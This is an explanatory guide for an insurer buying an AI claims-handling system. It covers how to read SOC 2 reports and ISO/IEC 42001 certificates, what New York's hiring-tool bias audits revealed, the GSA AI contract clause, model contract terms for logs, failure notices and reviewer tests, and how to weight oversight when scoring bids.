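A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, meaning the routines and technical safeguards the company uses to keep its promises to customers. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others. Processing integrity matters most here because it concerns whether the system handles data completely, accurately and with proper authorisation.

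The criteria don't require a vendor to have anyone review an AI system's recommendations, but if Vendor B lists its daily sample check as one of its controls, the accountant has to test it. The AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the criteria in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), so buyers may soon need to ask which version a report used.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews it uses to run its AI work, but not the product. The standard lists 38 controls, and a company may leave some out if it explains why in its statement of applicability. The accompanying guidance suggests human reviewers with authority to override the system, but the company sets its own oversight objectives. Vendors A and B could therefore both hold the certificate, with no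 reviewers and six reviewers respectively, if each had assessed its risks and followed its own procedures. The insurer should ask for the statement of applicability and check that the certificate covers the team that builds the claims product.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 to supplement its general standard for certifiers of management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management as a new certification market and sets specific requirements for auditors' competence. The insurer can ask which accreditation body checked Vendor A's certifier, and whether it did so under the new rules. A different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, covers the certification of AI products.

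The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a catalogue of AI controls and runs a public registry called STAR for AI. At Level 1, the only evidence is a questionnaire that the vendor answers about its own controls. Level 2 adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside body. In its guidelines for customers' auditors, the Alliance tells them to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits and arranges an independent assessment of its own AI use at least once a year.

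A newer scheme deals with AI more directly. In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A buyer should still find out whether the reviewers tested the people who oversee an agent or only the agent.

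### How to read a SOC 2 report

Suppose Vendor B sends the insurer its SOC 2 report. The insurer should read the system description first, because the report may cover Vendor B's hosting platform but not its claims product. The report may also exclude the upstream model provider, which accountants call "carving out" a supplier. If it does, the insurer needs a separate report on the model provider's own controls, because the accountant did not examine them.

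A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Vendor B's report is Type 2, but its period ended on 30 June, and Vendor B moved to a new upstream model in September. Nobody has examined the review process with the new model. Vendors often fill such a gap with a letter, signed by the vendor rather than the accountant, stating that nothing important has changed.

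The test results list exceptions, or cases where a control failed. Vendor B has promised that its reviewers check 300 recommendations every working day. Suppose the accountant picks 25 days and finds no signed record for three of them. That suggests the check lapsed on roughly one day in eight. The accountant's overall opinion can still be favourable if other controls make up for the lapse, so a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss it.

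Even if all 25 records were in order, Vendor B could plausibly have skipped the check on as many as 12 of the roughly 125 working days in the period. The records also show only that someone signed for the work. A seeded error test is needed to show whether they notice errors.

The most useful part for human oversight may be the list headed "complementary user entity controls", near the end of the system description. It contains the duties that the accountant assumed the customer would carry out. Vendor B's list might include approving every refusal, removing the accounts of adjusters who leave, and reviewing overrides each month. A vendor that advertises a human in the loop may have used this list to assign that job entirely to the buyer. The insurer should assign each duty to a named member of staff before it signs, because otherwise nobody will be responsible for it.

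### Certificates, product audits and the buyer's own validation

Company directors often use "audit" and "assurance" interchangeably, but Legara's *What boards should demand from AI* defines an audit as an independent examination against a stated standard, and assurance as the formal opinion that follows. Under the accounting profession's international rules, "reasonable assurance" requires work comparable to a financial audit, while "limited assurance" is closer to a review. A vendor that advertises "independent assurance" may have bought either level.

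The insurer also has to know what the auditor examined:

| | Certificate | Audit of one product | Buyer's own validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | How the vendor runs its AI work | One version of the claims product | The product with the insurer's claims, settings and adjusters |
| **Who does the work** | A certification body that the vendor hires | An outside specialist that the vendor or buyer hires | The insurer's staff, or a specialist it hires |
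| **What it could show about burst-pipe claims** | The vendor has a procedure for correcting faulty instructions | Version 4.2 misapplied the clause on gradual leaks in 3% of test claims | The insurer refused 1% of valid claims even after its adjusters' review |

American bank supervisors have long advised banks on validating models they buy. They replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026, though articles and sales material may still cite it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, allows for vendors withholding their code, data or methods. It still describes validation of vendor products as an important part of managing the risk, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it.

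The guidance divides validation into three kinds of work, a division the insurer could follow. To judge **conceptual soundness**, the insurer's staff would examine the product's design, assumptions and development data as far as Vendor B discloses them. They might ask how the system distinguishes a burst pipe from a gradual leak, and whether anyone tested it on older houses. Where the vendor won't explain how a model works, the guidance suggests comparing it with other models.

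**Outcomes analysis** compares what the model recommended with what turned out to be true. For the insurer, that could mean tracking 500 recommendations for six months to see which were contradicted by an adjuster, a later survey or an ombudsman. **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model's performance declines as conditions change, for instance after a wet winter or the launch of a new policy. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before then, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely until it is validated.

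The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be frank, and have enough standing to get things changed. A senior adjuster at the insurer has the knowledge, but may lack the independence and standing if they report to the claims director who promised the board a launch in March.

Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast, so even a bank could not rely on it for a claims system built on a language model. The accounting firm KPMG says the agencies plan to request information on AI models,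 including generative and agentic ones, so further guidance may follow.

The guidance is mainly about models, so the insurer would also have to carry out the outcomes analysis on the final decisions reached after adjusters review the recommendations.

### What New York's mandatory audits told buyers

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The employer usually leases the tool from a vendor.

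The audits are based on a figure called the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, only 14 had posted an audit report.

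The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, and of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer can avoid an audit by stating that its recruiters give the tool's score no special weight, and an applicant has no way to check. Other employers may have used no such tool, or posted the audit where the students could not find it.

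The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. A poor result could help an applicant sue, so a lawyer may well advise an employer to keep it private.

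*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the contents of 116 audits, found in 44 reports. Some used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants. Others pooled data from several employers, often without making clear how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling can also hide opposite biases, for example if a tool favours women for office jobs and men for warehouse jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

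Missing data was another problem, because in 83% of the audits the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 30 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 130, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for every ratio they could and found that 70% might have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share was 28%.

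The city did little to correct any of this. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

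Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 potential violations concerned the auditor's independence. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to investigate all the potential violations. It now has more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement across the department's work.

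New York's audits measure bias in a tool, so even a perfect audit would give a buyer no information about human oversight. New York's experience still matters to the insurer because, despite a legal duty, an independent auditor and a published report, buyers could not reliably tell how a tool would behave when they used it themselves.

### Who pays, what the auditor can see, and how long the result lasts

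A vendor usually chooses and pays its auditor, who wants to be hired again. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, auditors hired by factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

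AI audits may differ, but the incentive is the same. One auditor in New York awarded "pass" marks even where it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a tool. The insurer could weaken this incentive by choosing the auditor itself and sharing the cost with Vendor B's other customers. The fee should not depend on the result.

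Buyers also rely on auditors to have done the work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 (a security standard). The whistleblower also accused Delve of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied fabricating audit reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. To check an auditor, a buyer can look up the firm that signed the report, confirm its licence and ask how many days its staff spent on the work.

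Even an honest auditor needs access to the vendor's system. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the New York rules leave the auditor to decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Wright and colleagues add that such an audit requires the vendor's software and training data, to which neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access.

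Auditing human oversight requires a different kind of access. An auditor would need the raw logs instead of a summary, a chance to watch reviewers on an ordinary day, and permission to interview them without their manager present. To measure a catch rate, the auditor would also have to plant errors. If Vendor B allowed only a video call and a folder of procedures, the auditor could confirm only that the procedures exist. The insurer may need a contractual right to send its own auditor.

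Some audit results also go out of date faster than others. If Vendor B updates its product every month, an annual product audit examines one version in twelve. A certificate for the vendor's management system may stay informative for longer, because a company can change its model without changing its procedures. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. The Cloud Security Alliance wants customers' auditors to ask how the customer maintains assurance after a model update or a change at an upstream provider.

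### Attempts to build a better market

The British government has tried to improve the supply of auditors. It estimated in 2024 that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK, contributing about £1 billion a year to the economy. In its 2025 roadmap for the market, the government identified uneven quality, a shortage of skills and assurers' poor access to information as obstacles. It proposed a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills an assurer needs, guidance on the information vendors should share and an £11 million fund for new methods. These plans address the right problems, but buyers still have to judge an auditor's competence largely for themselves. Legara also writes that auditors' skills in AI are not yet consistent across the profession.

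In January 2026, AVERI, a new American non-profit founded by OpenAI's former policy adviser Miles Brundage, proposed regular outside audits of the leading AI developers. The audits would have four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already commission, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. The insurer could learn a good deal about its upstream provider from such audits, but very little about Vendor B's screens or its own adjusters' workload.

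### Questions to ask about an auditor's report

The insurer can ask Vendor B the same questions whether the vendor provides a SOC 2 report, a certificate or a product audit. It should also ask to speak with the auditor for half an hour, as the auditor may explain what the report leaves out.

| Question | Answer that should worry the insurer |
|---|---|
| Which product, version and dates did the auditor examine? | "Our platform", with no version number |
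| Whose reviewers did the auditor examine, the vendor's or a customer's? | The auditor examined only the software |
| Did the auditor see reviewers at work, or only the written procedure? | The auditor read the procedure and interviewed a manager |
| Did anyone measure how many errors reviewers caught, and how many correct outputs they rejected? | The auditor confirmed that every case had an approval |
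| Did the auditor try the override and the stop button? | The auditor saw them in a slide presentation |
| Who drew the sample of cases, and from which records? | The vendor supplied 25 examples |
| What did the auditor ask for and not receive? | The vendor does not know, or will not say |
| Which exceptions concerned human review, and who checked that the vendor had fixed them? | The vendor states that it has fixed them |
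| Which oversight duties did the auditor assume the customer would perform? | All of them |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, and what else does the auditor sell to the vendor? | The auditor also designed the controls |
| What has changed since the audit, and what did the vendor test again? | A new upstream model, and nothing |

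## Contract terms that secure access to the evidence

Suppose Vendor B answers all of these questions well and the insurer signs a contract in January. By October, Vendor B has moved to a new upstream model, redesigned the review screen and cut its own review team from six people to three. The evidence the insurer gathered before signing no longer matches the product or the team. The insurer can ask for new evidence, but Vendor B may charge extra, delay or refuse unless the contract gives the insurer a right to it.

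The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many federal agencies use, has written such rights into a standard clause, 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, after two drafts and many objections from vendors. Most buyers could not impose it unchanged, but they can learn from it which rights vendors resist.

### Which changes call for a new test

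Vendors update their products often, and nobody should have to repeat a ten-week test after a minor change such as a spelling correction. The contract therefore has to define a material change, and the vendor should not decide alone whether a change meets the definition.

GSA's June draft required 30 days' written notice before a planned material change. Its examples, quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), include replacing a model, replacing a company in the supply chain and reducing data protection. They clearly cover Vendor B's new model, but not its new screen or its smaller review team. The insurer could instead list changes according to the evidence they undermine:

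| Change | Evidence it undermines | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New upstream model | Accuracy figure and catch rate | Test on closed claims, then planted errors |
| New instructions on leaks | Accuracy on leak claims | Test on closed leak claims |
| Redesigned review screen | Catch rate and false override rate | Planted errors and a sample of ordinary claims |
| Smaller review team at the vendor | Written description of oversight | Time-per-case calculation, then planted errors |
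| Higher limit for automatic payments | Estimate of wrong outcomes after review | The estimate, with a sample of the newly automatic payments |
| New log format | Trial reconstruction | Reconstruction of five decisions |

Vendor B may not know that its upstream provider has changed something, or may think the change too small to report. The insurer can look for unannounced changes by running the same 500 closed claims through the live system every month. It should first run them several times in one week to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The contract should forbid Vendor B from training the system on these claims. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), treated the government's test data as government property and banned its use for training.

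### What the government can see and test

The final clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a large language model as a material feature. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, including those that users accept by clicking. The insurer should copy this rule. Otherwise, if an adjuster clicks "accept" on a new screen, Vendor B might argue that the insurer has agreed to weaker audit rights.

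The March draft required vendors to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that worked in several steps had to summarise them, explain which model it had chosen for each task and link to the sources it had used. Under the final version, as described in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the vendor must provide a summary of recorded actions, model choices, sources and "human-reviewer access" through a documented software interface. This applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract starts, the vendor must use best efforts to develop it and offer an alternative in the meantime.

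If a vendor's product keeps few records, the vendor may not have to give the government much evidence. The term "human-reviewer access" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a record of who opened the data or a way for reviewers to see the summary. The insurer needs both, as well as each reviewer's decision.

The government may also run its own automated tests on the live system, as configured for its users. This is much better than testing a separate copy prepared by the vendor. The March draft let the government keep its test cases secret, which makes it harder for a vendor to prepare for them. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that the June draft required GSA to reveal them only if it penalised a vendor over bias.

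An automated test covers only the system's answers, so the insurer needs a separate right to plant errors in its adjusters' work.

### Notice of changes and time to test them

Under the final wording of the GSA policy, a vendor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse, according to the news site FedScoop (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The seven days begin when the vendor identifies the change, so the government may hear about it long after it happened.

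Suppose Vendor B rewrites its instructions on 1 June, notices on 22 June that refusals have become less reliable, and tells the insurer on 29 June. Vendor B has met the deadline, but the insurer has already handled about 8,000 claims under the new instructions and refused perhaps 400 of them. A vendor that never checks its changes would have nothing to report. The insurer should also require Vendor B to check a sample of recommendations in the week after every update. The insurer can replace "materially" with a threshold, such as a fall of two percentage points in accuracy on an agreed set of claims.

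Before replacing a model, a vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one while the old one is still running. Zava gives the minimum as 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

A 30-day window is long enough to run 1,000 closed claims through both models and compare their mistakes, but short for testing how well adjusters catch errors. The insurer's earlier test planted four errors a day and took ten weeks to reach 200. At that rate, the window's 21 or so working days allow 84 planted errors. If adjusters caught 65% of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 75%. The insurer would notice a collapse in the catch rate but could easily miss a fall of five points. It could use the new model for windscreen claims first, and keep the old one for refusals until it has planted more errors.

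The vendor often doesn't control the date. If an upstream provider withdraws a model, GSA's clause gives the vendor five business days to pass on the notice and requires only best efforts to provide the replacement once it becomes available. Zava mentions that Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, which is 61 days' notice. If Vendor B had used that model, taken the full five business days to tell the insurer and then spent four weeks adapting its product, the insurer would have had 26 days for its tests.

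Vendor B controls its own product, so it can agree to pause refusal recommendations and automatic payments until the insurer has finished testing, even though it can't promise that its upstream provider will wait.

### Suspension and notice of violations

The final clause lets the government suspend use of a system at any time. The June draft allowed it to do so only until the vendor dealt with performance issues, which might have led to arguments about whether any issues existed.

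A buyer can use its right to suspend the system only if it can work without it. If adjusters need 12 minutes to decide a claim without a recommendation, the insurer's four adjusters could decide 120 of the 400 claims that arrive each day, and 1,400 would be waiting after a week. The insurer might therefore never suspend the system. If it could suspend only the refusals, however, the adjusters would have about 20 extra claims a day to decide, or roughly four hours' work in total. The contract should therefore let the insurer suspend one function at a time and stop paying for that function while it is suspended.

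The vendor must also tell the government within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. Both drafts set a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents, as defined by a federal cybersecurity law. The Coalition, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected that the June draft didn't define incidents specific to AI. This gap matters to buyers too. If the system misreads a flood exclusion and refuses a valid claim, there has been no security breach, and the vendor may not have violated the clause. The vendor would then not have to report the mistake under either requirement, so the insurer needs a term that covers such failures.

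### How the clause changed

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of violations | None | 72 hours, for "any known non-adherence" | 72 hours, for material violations |
| Vendor's duty regarding its AI suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | Due diligence in choosing and overseeing them | Best efforts to vet them |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
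| Vendor's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Reasonable costs, with a cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the main dispute was over who should be responsible for a model the vendor doesn't control. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for them. Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of a freely available model might never receive government data, and so could not sensibly take on duties to protect it.

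The Coalition made the most practical objection, which was that large model providers sell on standard terms they will not negotiate, so a vendor can't force them to accept GSA's conditions or sign a statement of compliance for each customer. It wanted GSA to accept documents that providers already publish, such as SOC 2 reports, but these would be weak evidence of human oversight.

Some of the objections improved the clause. Requiring notice of "any known non-adherence" would have included late paperwork, and an official who receives 50 trivial notices may overlook a serious one. The final clause also extends duties to subcontractors only if they handle government data. The June draft had already protected trade secrets when the government asks for documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

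The qualifiers are more worrying because a vendor that promises "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts" promises only to try, so it can fail to deliver without breaking the contract. To prove a breach, the buyer has to show what else the vendor could have done, and most of the evidence for that is in the vendor's emails. GSA's evaluation window had this weakness from the start, because the March draft required only "reasonable effort".

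The insurer can accept such wording for things that depend on the upstream provider, if the contract lists the steps that count as an effort. The contract might require Vendor B to forward the provider's notice within two days, request early access in writing and show the insurer the reply. But Vendor B controls its own logs, screens, reviewers and failure record, so the insurer should insist on firm promises about those.

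The clause may still change, because formal rulemaking will follow. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that it can use immediately. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the clause a significant improvement on the drafts, while an industry group warns that parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

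### Terms that can destroy evidence

A privacy term can accidentally prevent oversight. The June draft required vendors to stop their staff from viewing government data during normal operations, and the Coalition asked whether people could still review outputs for safety or quality. If the insurer's lawyers copied that restriction, Vendor B's reviewers could no longer check samples of the insurer's claims. The contract should name the people who may see claims for these checks and require a record of what they open.

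Deletion terms carry a similar risk. The final clause requires vendors to permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The drafts counted logs of the system's work as government data. An insurer with the same term should obtain a complete export that its own staff can open before it tells Vendor B to delete anything.

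### European and Australian model clauses

In March 2025 a group of European public buyers, supported by the European Commission, published updated model clauses for buying AI. The full version is for high-risk systems and follows the AI Act, so the supplier has to design the system for effective human oversight, have it record events automatically and cooperate with audits. A lighter version covers other systems, which probably include the insurer's. The clauses leave the details of oversight to annexes that the buyer and supplier fill in together. If they write only "a human reviews the output", the contract will be vague about how oversight works. The clauses also leave out price and liability, so the buyer has to decide separately what happens if the supplier breaches the clauses.

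Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes two sets of contract clauses. One is for sellers that supply an AI system, and covers matters such as human oversight and record-keeping. The other is for sellers that use AI while providing another service, and is meant to ensure that the buyer knows about this use and that the seller keeps records of it. The insurer might need similar clauses for its loss adjusters and law firms, which may already be using AI on its claims without saying so.

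GSA's clause is more useful on testing and changes of model, while the European clauses tie oversight more closely to the people who do it. An insurer could combine the two but would still have to write its own term for seeded error tests.

### What smaller buyers can obtain

Even GSA had to accept "efforts" commitments on several points, and some companies warned that they might seek government work through other agencies' contracts. Zava advises private buyers to borrow the clause's structure but not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

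Vendors' standard contracts mainly protect vendors. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability but only 38% capped the customer's. A low cap on the vendor's liability weakens the customer's other contractual rights, because it limits what the vendor can lose by ignoring them. There is much less data on how many vendors grant audit rights or hand over raw logs.

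A small buyer should start with rights that cost the vendor little. Once Vendor B has built a log export or a tool for planting errors, it can offer that to every customer, and it can send them all the same failure notice. Customers can also share one auditor and one report instead of each sending their own auditor. If Vendor B refuses to let anyone test a new version in advance, the insurer can ask for a one-year contract, or for the right to leave without penalty if the new version fails its tests.

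An insurer in the EU can also cite the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The Act requires contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. Paying claims is probably such a function. Most other insurers in the EU have to ask for the same rights, so Vendor B can hardly call the request unusual.

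Buyers can also combine their purchasing power. The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the big model providers and publish a list of those that accept, so that vendors don't each have to negotiate alone. The GovAI Coalition, whose questionnaire many US public bodies use, also offers them a template agreement for vendors. However, any gaps in a shared contract will affect every buyer that adopts it unchanged. Competing insurers should take legal advice before they buy together, but their trade association could publish standard terms for all of them.

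### When the buyer can change only the outputs

Even a buyer that discovers a problem may be unable to fix it. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in colleges that buy systems to predict which students may drop out, so that advisers can contact them. The contract usually leaves the vendor in control of the model, and the college can do little except adjust the predictions.

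McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and a research system of the same kind. They worked under the limits a buyer would typically face, unable to inspect, change or retrain the model, and tried six ways of making its predictions fairer to different groups of students. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of the six favoured groups that were already better off, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The researchers call the result "fairness theatre", in which the figures on the college's dashboard become more equal while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

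The study covered only one college, simulated the limits of a contract and did not test audit rights. But an audit that produced only a report would leave the insurer in much the same position. Suppose an auditor finds that the system wrongly refuses claims from one district twice as often as claims from another. The insurer can send more of that district's claims to adjusters, who will then have less time for other claims. Only Vendor B can find out why the model treats the district differently. The contract should therefore require Vendor B to investigate serious findings and correct their causes by a fixed date, and allow the insurer to end the contract if Vendor B doesn't.

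An audit right can also go unused. Vendor B might require 60 days' notice and charge for its staff's time, while the insurer has no budget for an auditor. The insurer can put the date of the first audit in the contract and set aside the money when it signs. It should also try its other rights during the pilot, as Zava recommends, by retrieving an action summary and running a test on the live system.

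### Model wording for three rights

The insurer's lawyers would have to adapt the following terms to local law and fill in the period in brackets.

> **Logs.** Every night, the Vendor shall send the Insurer a complete copy of the audit log for the Insurer's claims, in a format that the Insurer can read without the Vendor's software. The log shall identify each reviewer individually and show what they decided and when. The Vendor shall keep the log for [period] and shall not delete it before the Insurer confirms in writing that it holds a complete copy.

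> **Failure notices.** The Vendor shall notify the Insurer within 72 hours after it learns of a failure, at any customer, that could cause a wrong decision on the Insurer's claims. The Vendor shall state who detected the failure and how long detection took, and shall list the Insurer's affected claims as soon as it can identify them. It shall not delay the notice in order to find the cause.

> **Reviewer tests.** The Insurer may test how many errors reviewers, including the Vendor's own, catch up to four times a year and after every material change. The Vendor shall provide a tool for placing prepared claims in the normal queue and shall not tell reviewers which claims they are. The Vendor shall ensure that no prepared claim leads to a payment or a letter, and shall not use these claims to train any system. After a material change, the Insurer may suspend any function of the system and stop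 paying for that function until the Insurer has completed a test.

Vendor B will probably object most to the words "at any customer", but the insurer can let it omit the other customers' names. If Vendor B refuses to send the log every night, a weekly copy would still be useful, although the insurer could be missing up to a week of records in a dispute. If Vendor B will grant only one of the three rights, the insurer should probably choose the logs, because it can find some failures in them without Vendor B's help.

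## How the evidence enters a purchasing or board decision

The insurer will negotiate these terms only with the vendor that wins its evaluation, and the design of the score sheet may decide which vendor that is. Suppose the panel marks both bids out of 100 on four criteria, with a higher mark for a lower price:

| Criterion | Weight | Vendor A | Vendor B | Effect on Vendor B's total, compared with Vendor A's |
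|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 97 | 90 | −2.8 |
| Price | 30% | 85 | 75 | −3.0 |
| Features | 20% | 90 | 75 | −3.0 |
| Oversight | 10% | 10 | 85 | +7.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **83.3** | **82.0** | **−1.3** |

Vendor A wins, although it has shown the insurer almost no evidence about oversight. It would still have won, by 82.3 to 82.0, with a mark of zero for oversight.

The result is also fragile, because Vendor B would win if the panel gave oversight 12% and reduced the other weights in proportion. The UK government's *Bid Evaluation Guidance Note* (2021) tells public buyers to test their scoring model on different scenarios before finalising it. The insurer should do this before any bids arrive, because afterwards its staff could pick weights that favour the vendor they prefer.

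Giving a criterion more weight doesn't help if the evaluators can't tell good answers from bad ones. According to the UK guidance, price may decide a purchase even when quality has the larger weight, if most bidders get the same mark for quality. Similarly, if the panel gives every description of oversight 70 out of 100, the oversight criterion won't affect the ranking.

Vendors may put less work into answers that earn few marks. The World Bank's *Evaluating Bids and Proposals* describes the purchase of an airport terminal in Solomon Islands, in which technical criteria, including sustainability, carried 30% of the marks. In an earlier, similar purchase, technical criteria carried 10%, and bidders responded much more weakly on sustainability. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that giving oversight a 10% weight may lead vendors to submit thin answers, which then seem to justify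 the low weight.

### Minimum scores and what they cost

The insurer could instead reject any bid that scores below 50 for oversight. This would exclude Vendor A, whatever its accuracy. The World Bank suggests a minimum like this for a criterion with a low weight that is critical to the outcome.

Public buyers must announce such a rule in advance. The UK's *Procurement Act 2023* requires them to specify whether failing a criterion disqualifies a bid, and to keep their criteria proportionate to the contract. In 2018 the EU's highest court upheld a Basque music college's rule that bidders needed 35 of the 50 technical points before it would consider their price (summarised in Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell*). The law firm Bevan Brittan (2018) says buyers may apply such a minimum however few bidders remain. A private insurer has more freedom, but it should still announce the minimum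 so that Vendor A can improve its answer.

A minimum reduces competition. The World Bank warns that a buyer who sets it too high may have to reject most or all of the bids. At 90, the insurer would have had to reject Vendor B too. Even at 50, only Vendor B qualifies, and if it finds that out, it has little reason to lower its price. Before setting the minimum, the insurer can reduce this risk by asking several vendors what evidence they could supply.

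The insurer might also reject the better product. If adjusters caught errors equally well with both systems, the more accurate one would normally leave fewer wrong outcomes. Vendor A's mark of 10 reflects what it disclosed, and it may do more than that. The UK guidance tells buyers to consider whether a requirement matters enough to reject a bid regardless of its other benefits. Oversight probably matters that much for a system that recommends refusing house-fire claims, but it may not for one that only approves claims for cracked windscreens.

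The minimum score is most likely to fail by letting vendors pass on paperwork alone. A vendor with a skilled proposal writer could score 60 for a process that nobody follows. The insurer could prevent this by capping the mark for a written description at 40. To reach 50, a vendor would then need a log export, raw test counts or a stop button that the panel has pressed.

The insurer could also replace part of the score with yes-or-no questions, which the UK guidance recommends for mandatory requirements because they leave evaluators no room for subjective judgement. A vendor can answer a question like "Will you let us plant errors in the live queue?" without a proposal writer, and the insurer can copy a "yes" into the contract.

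### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

Testing the claims adjusters with planted errors would take about 190 hours of staff time. Two senior adjusters would need a combined 100 hours to check 200 planted claims, each spending 15 minutes per claim. The adjusters under test would spend another ten hours reviewing the same claims. Rechecking 400 ordinary claims to measure false overrides would take 80 hours, at 12 minutes per claim. This much staff time is reasonable for a system that handles 100,000 claims a year, but not for one that only drafts letters.

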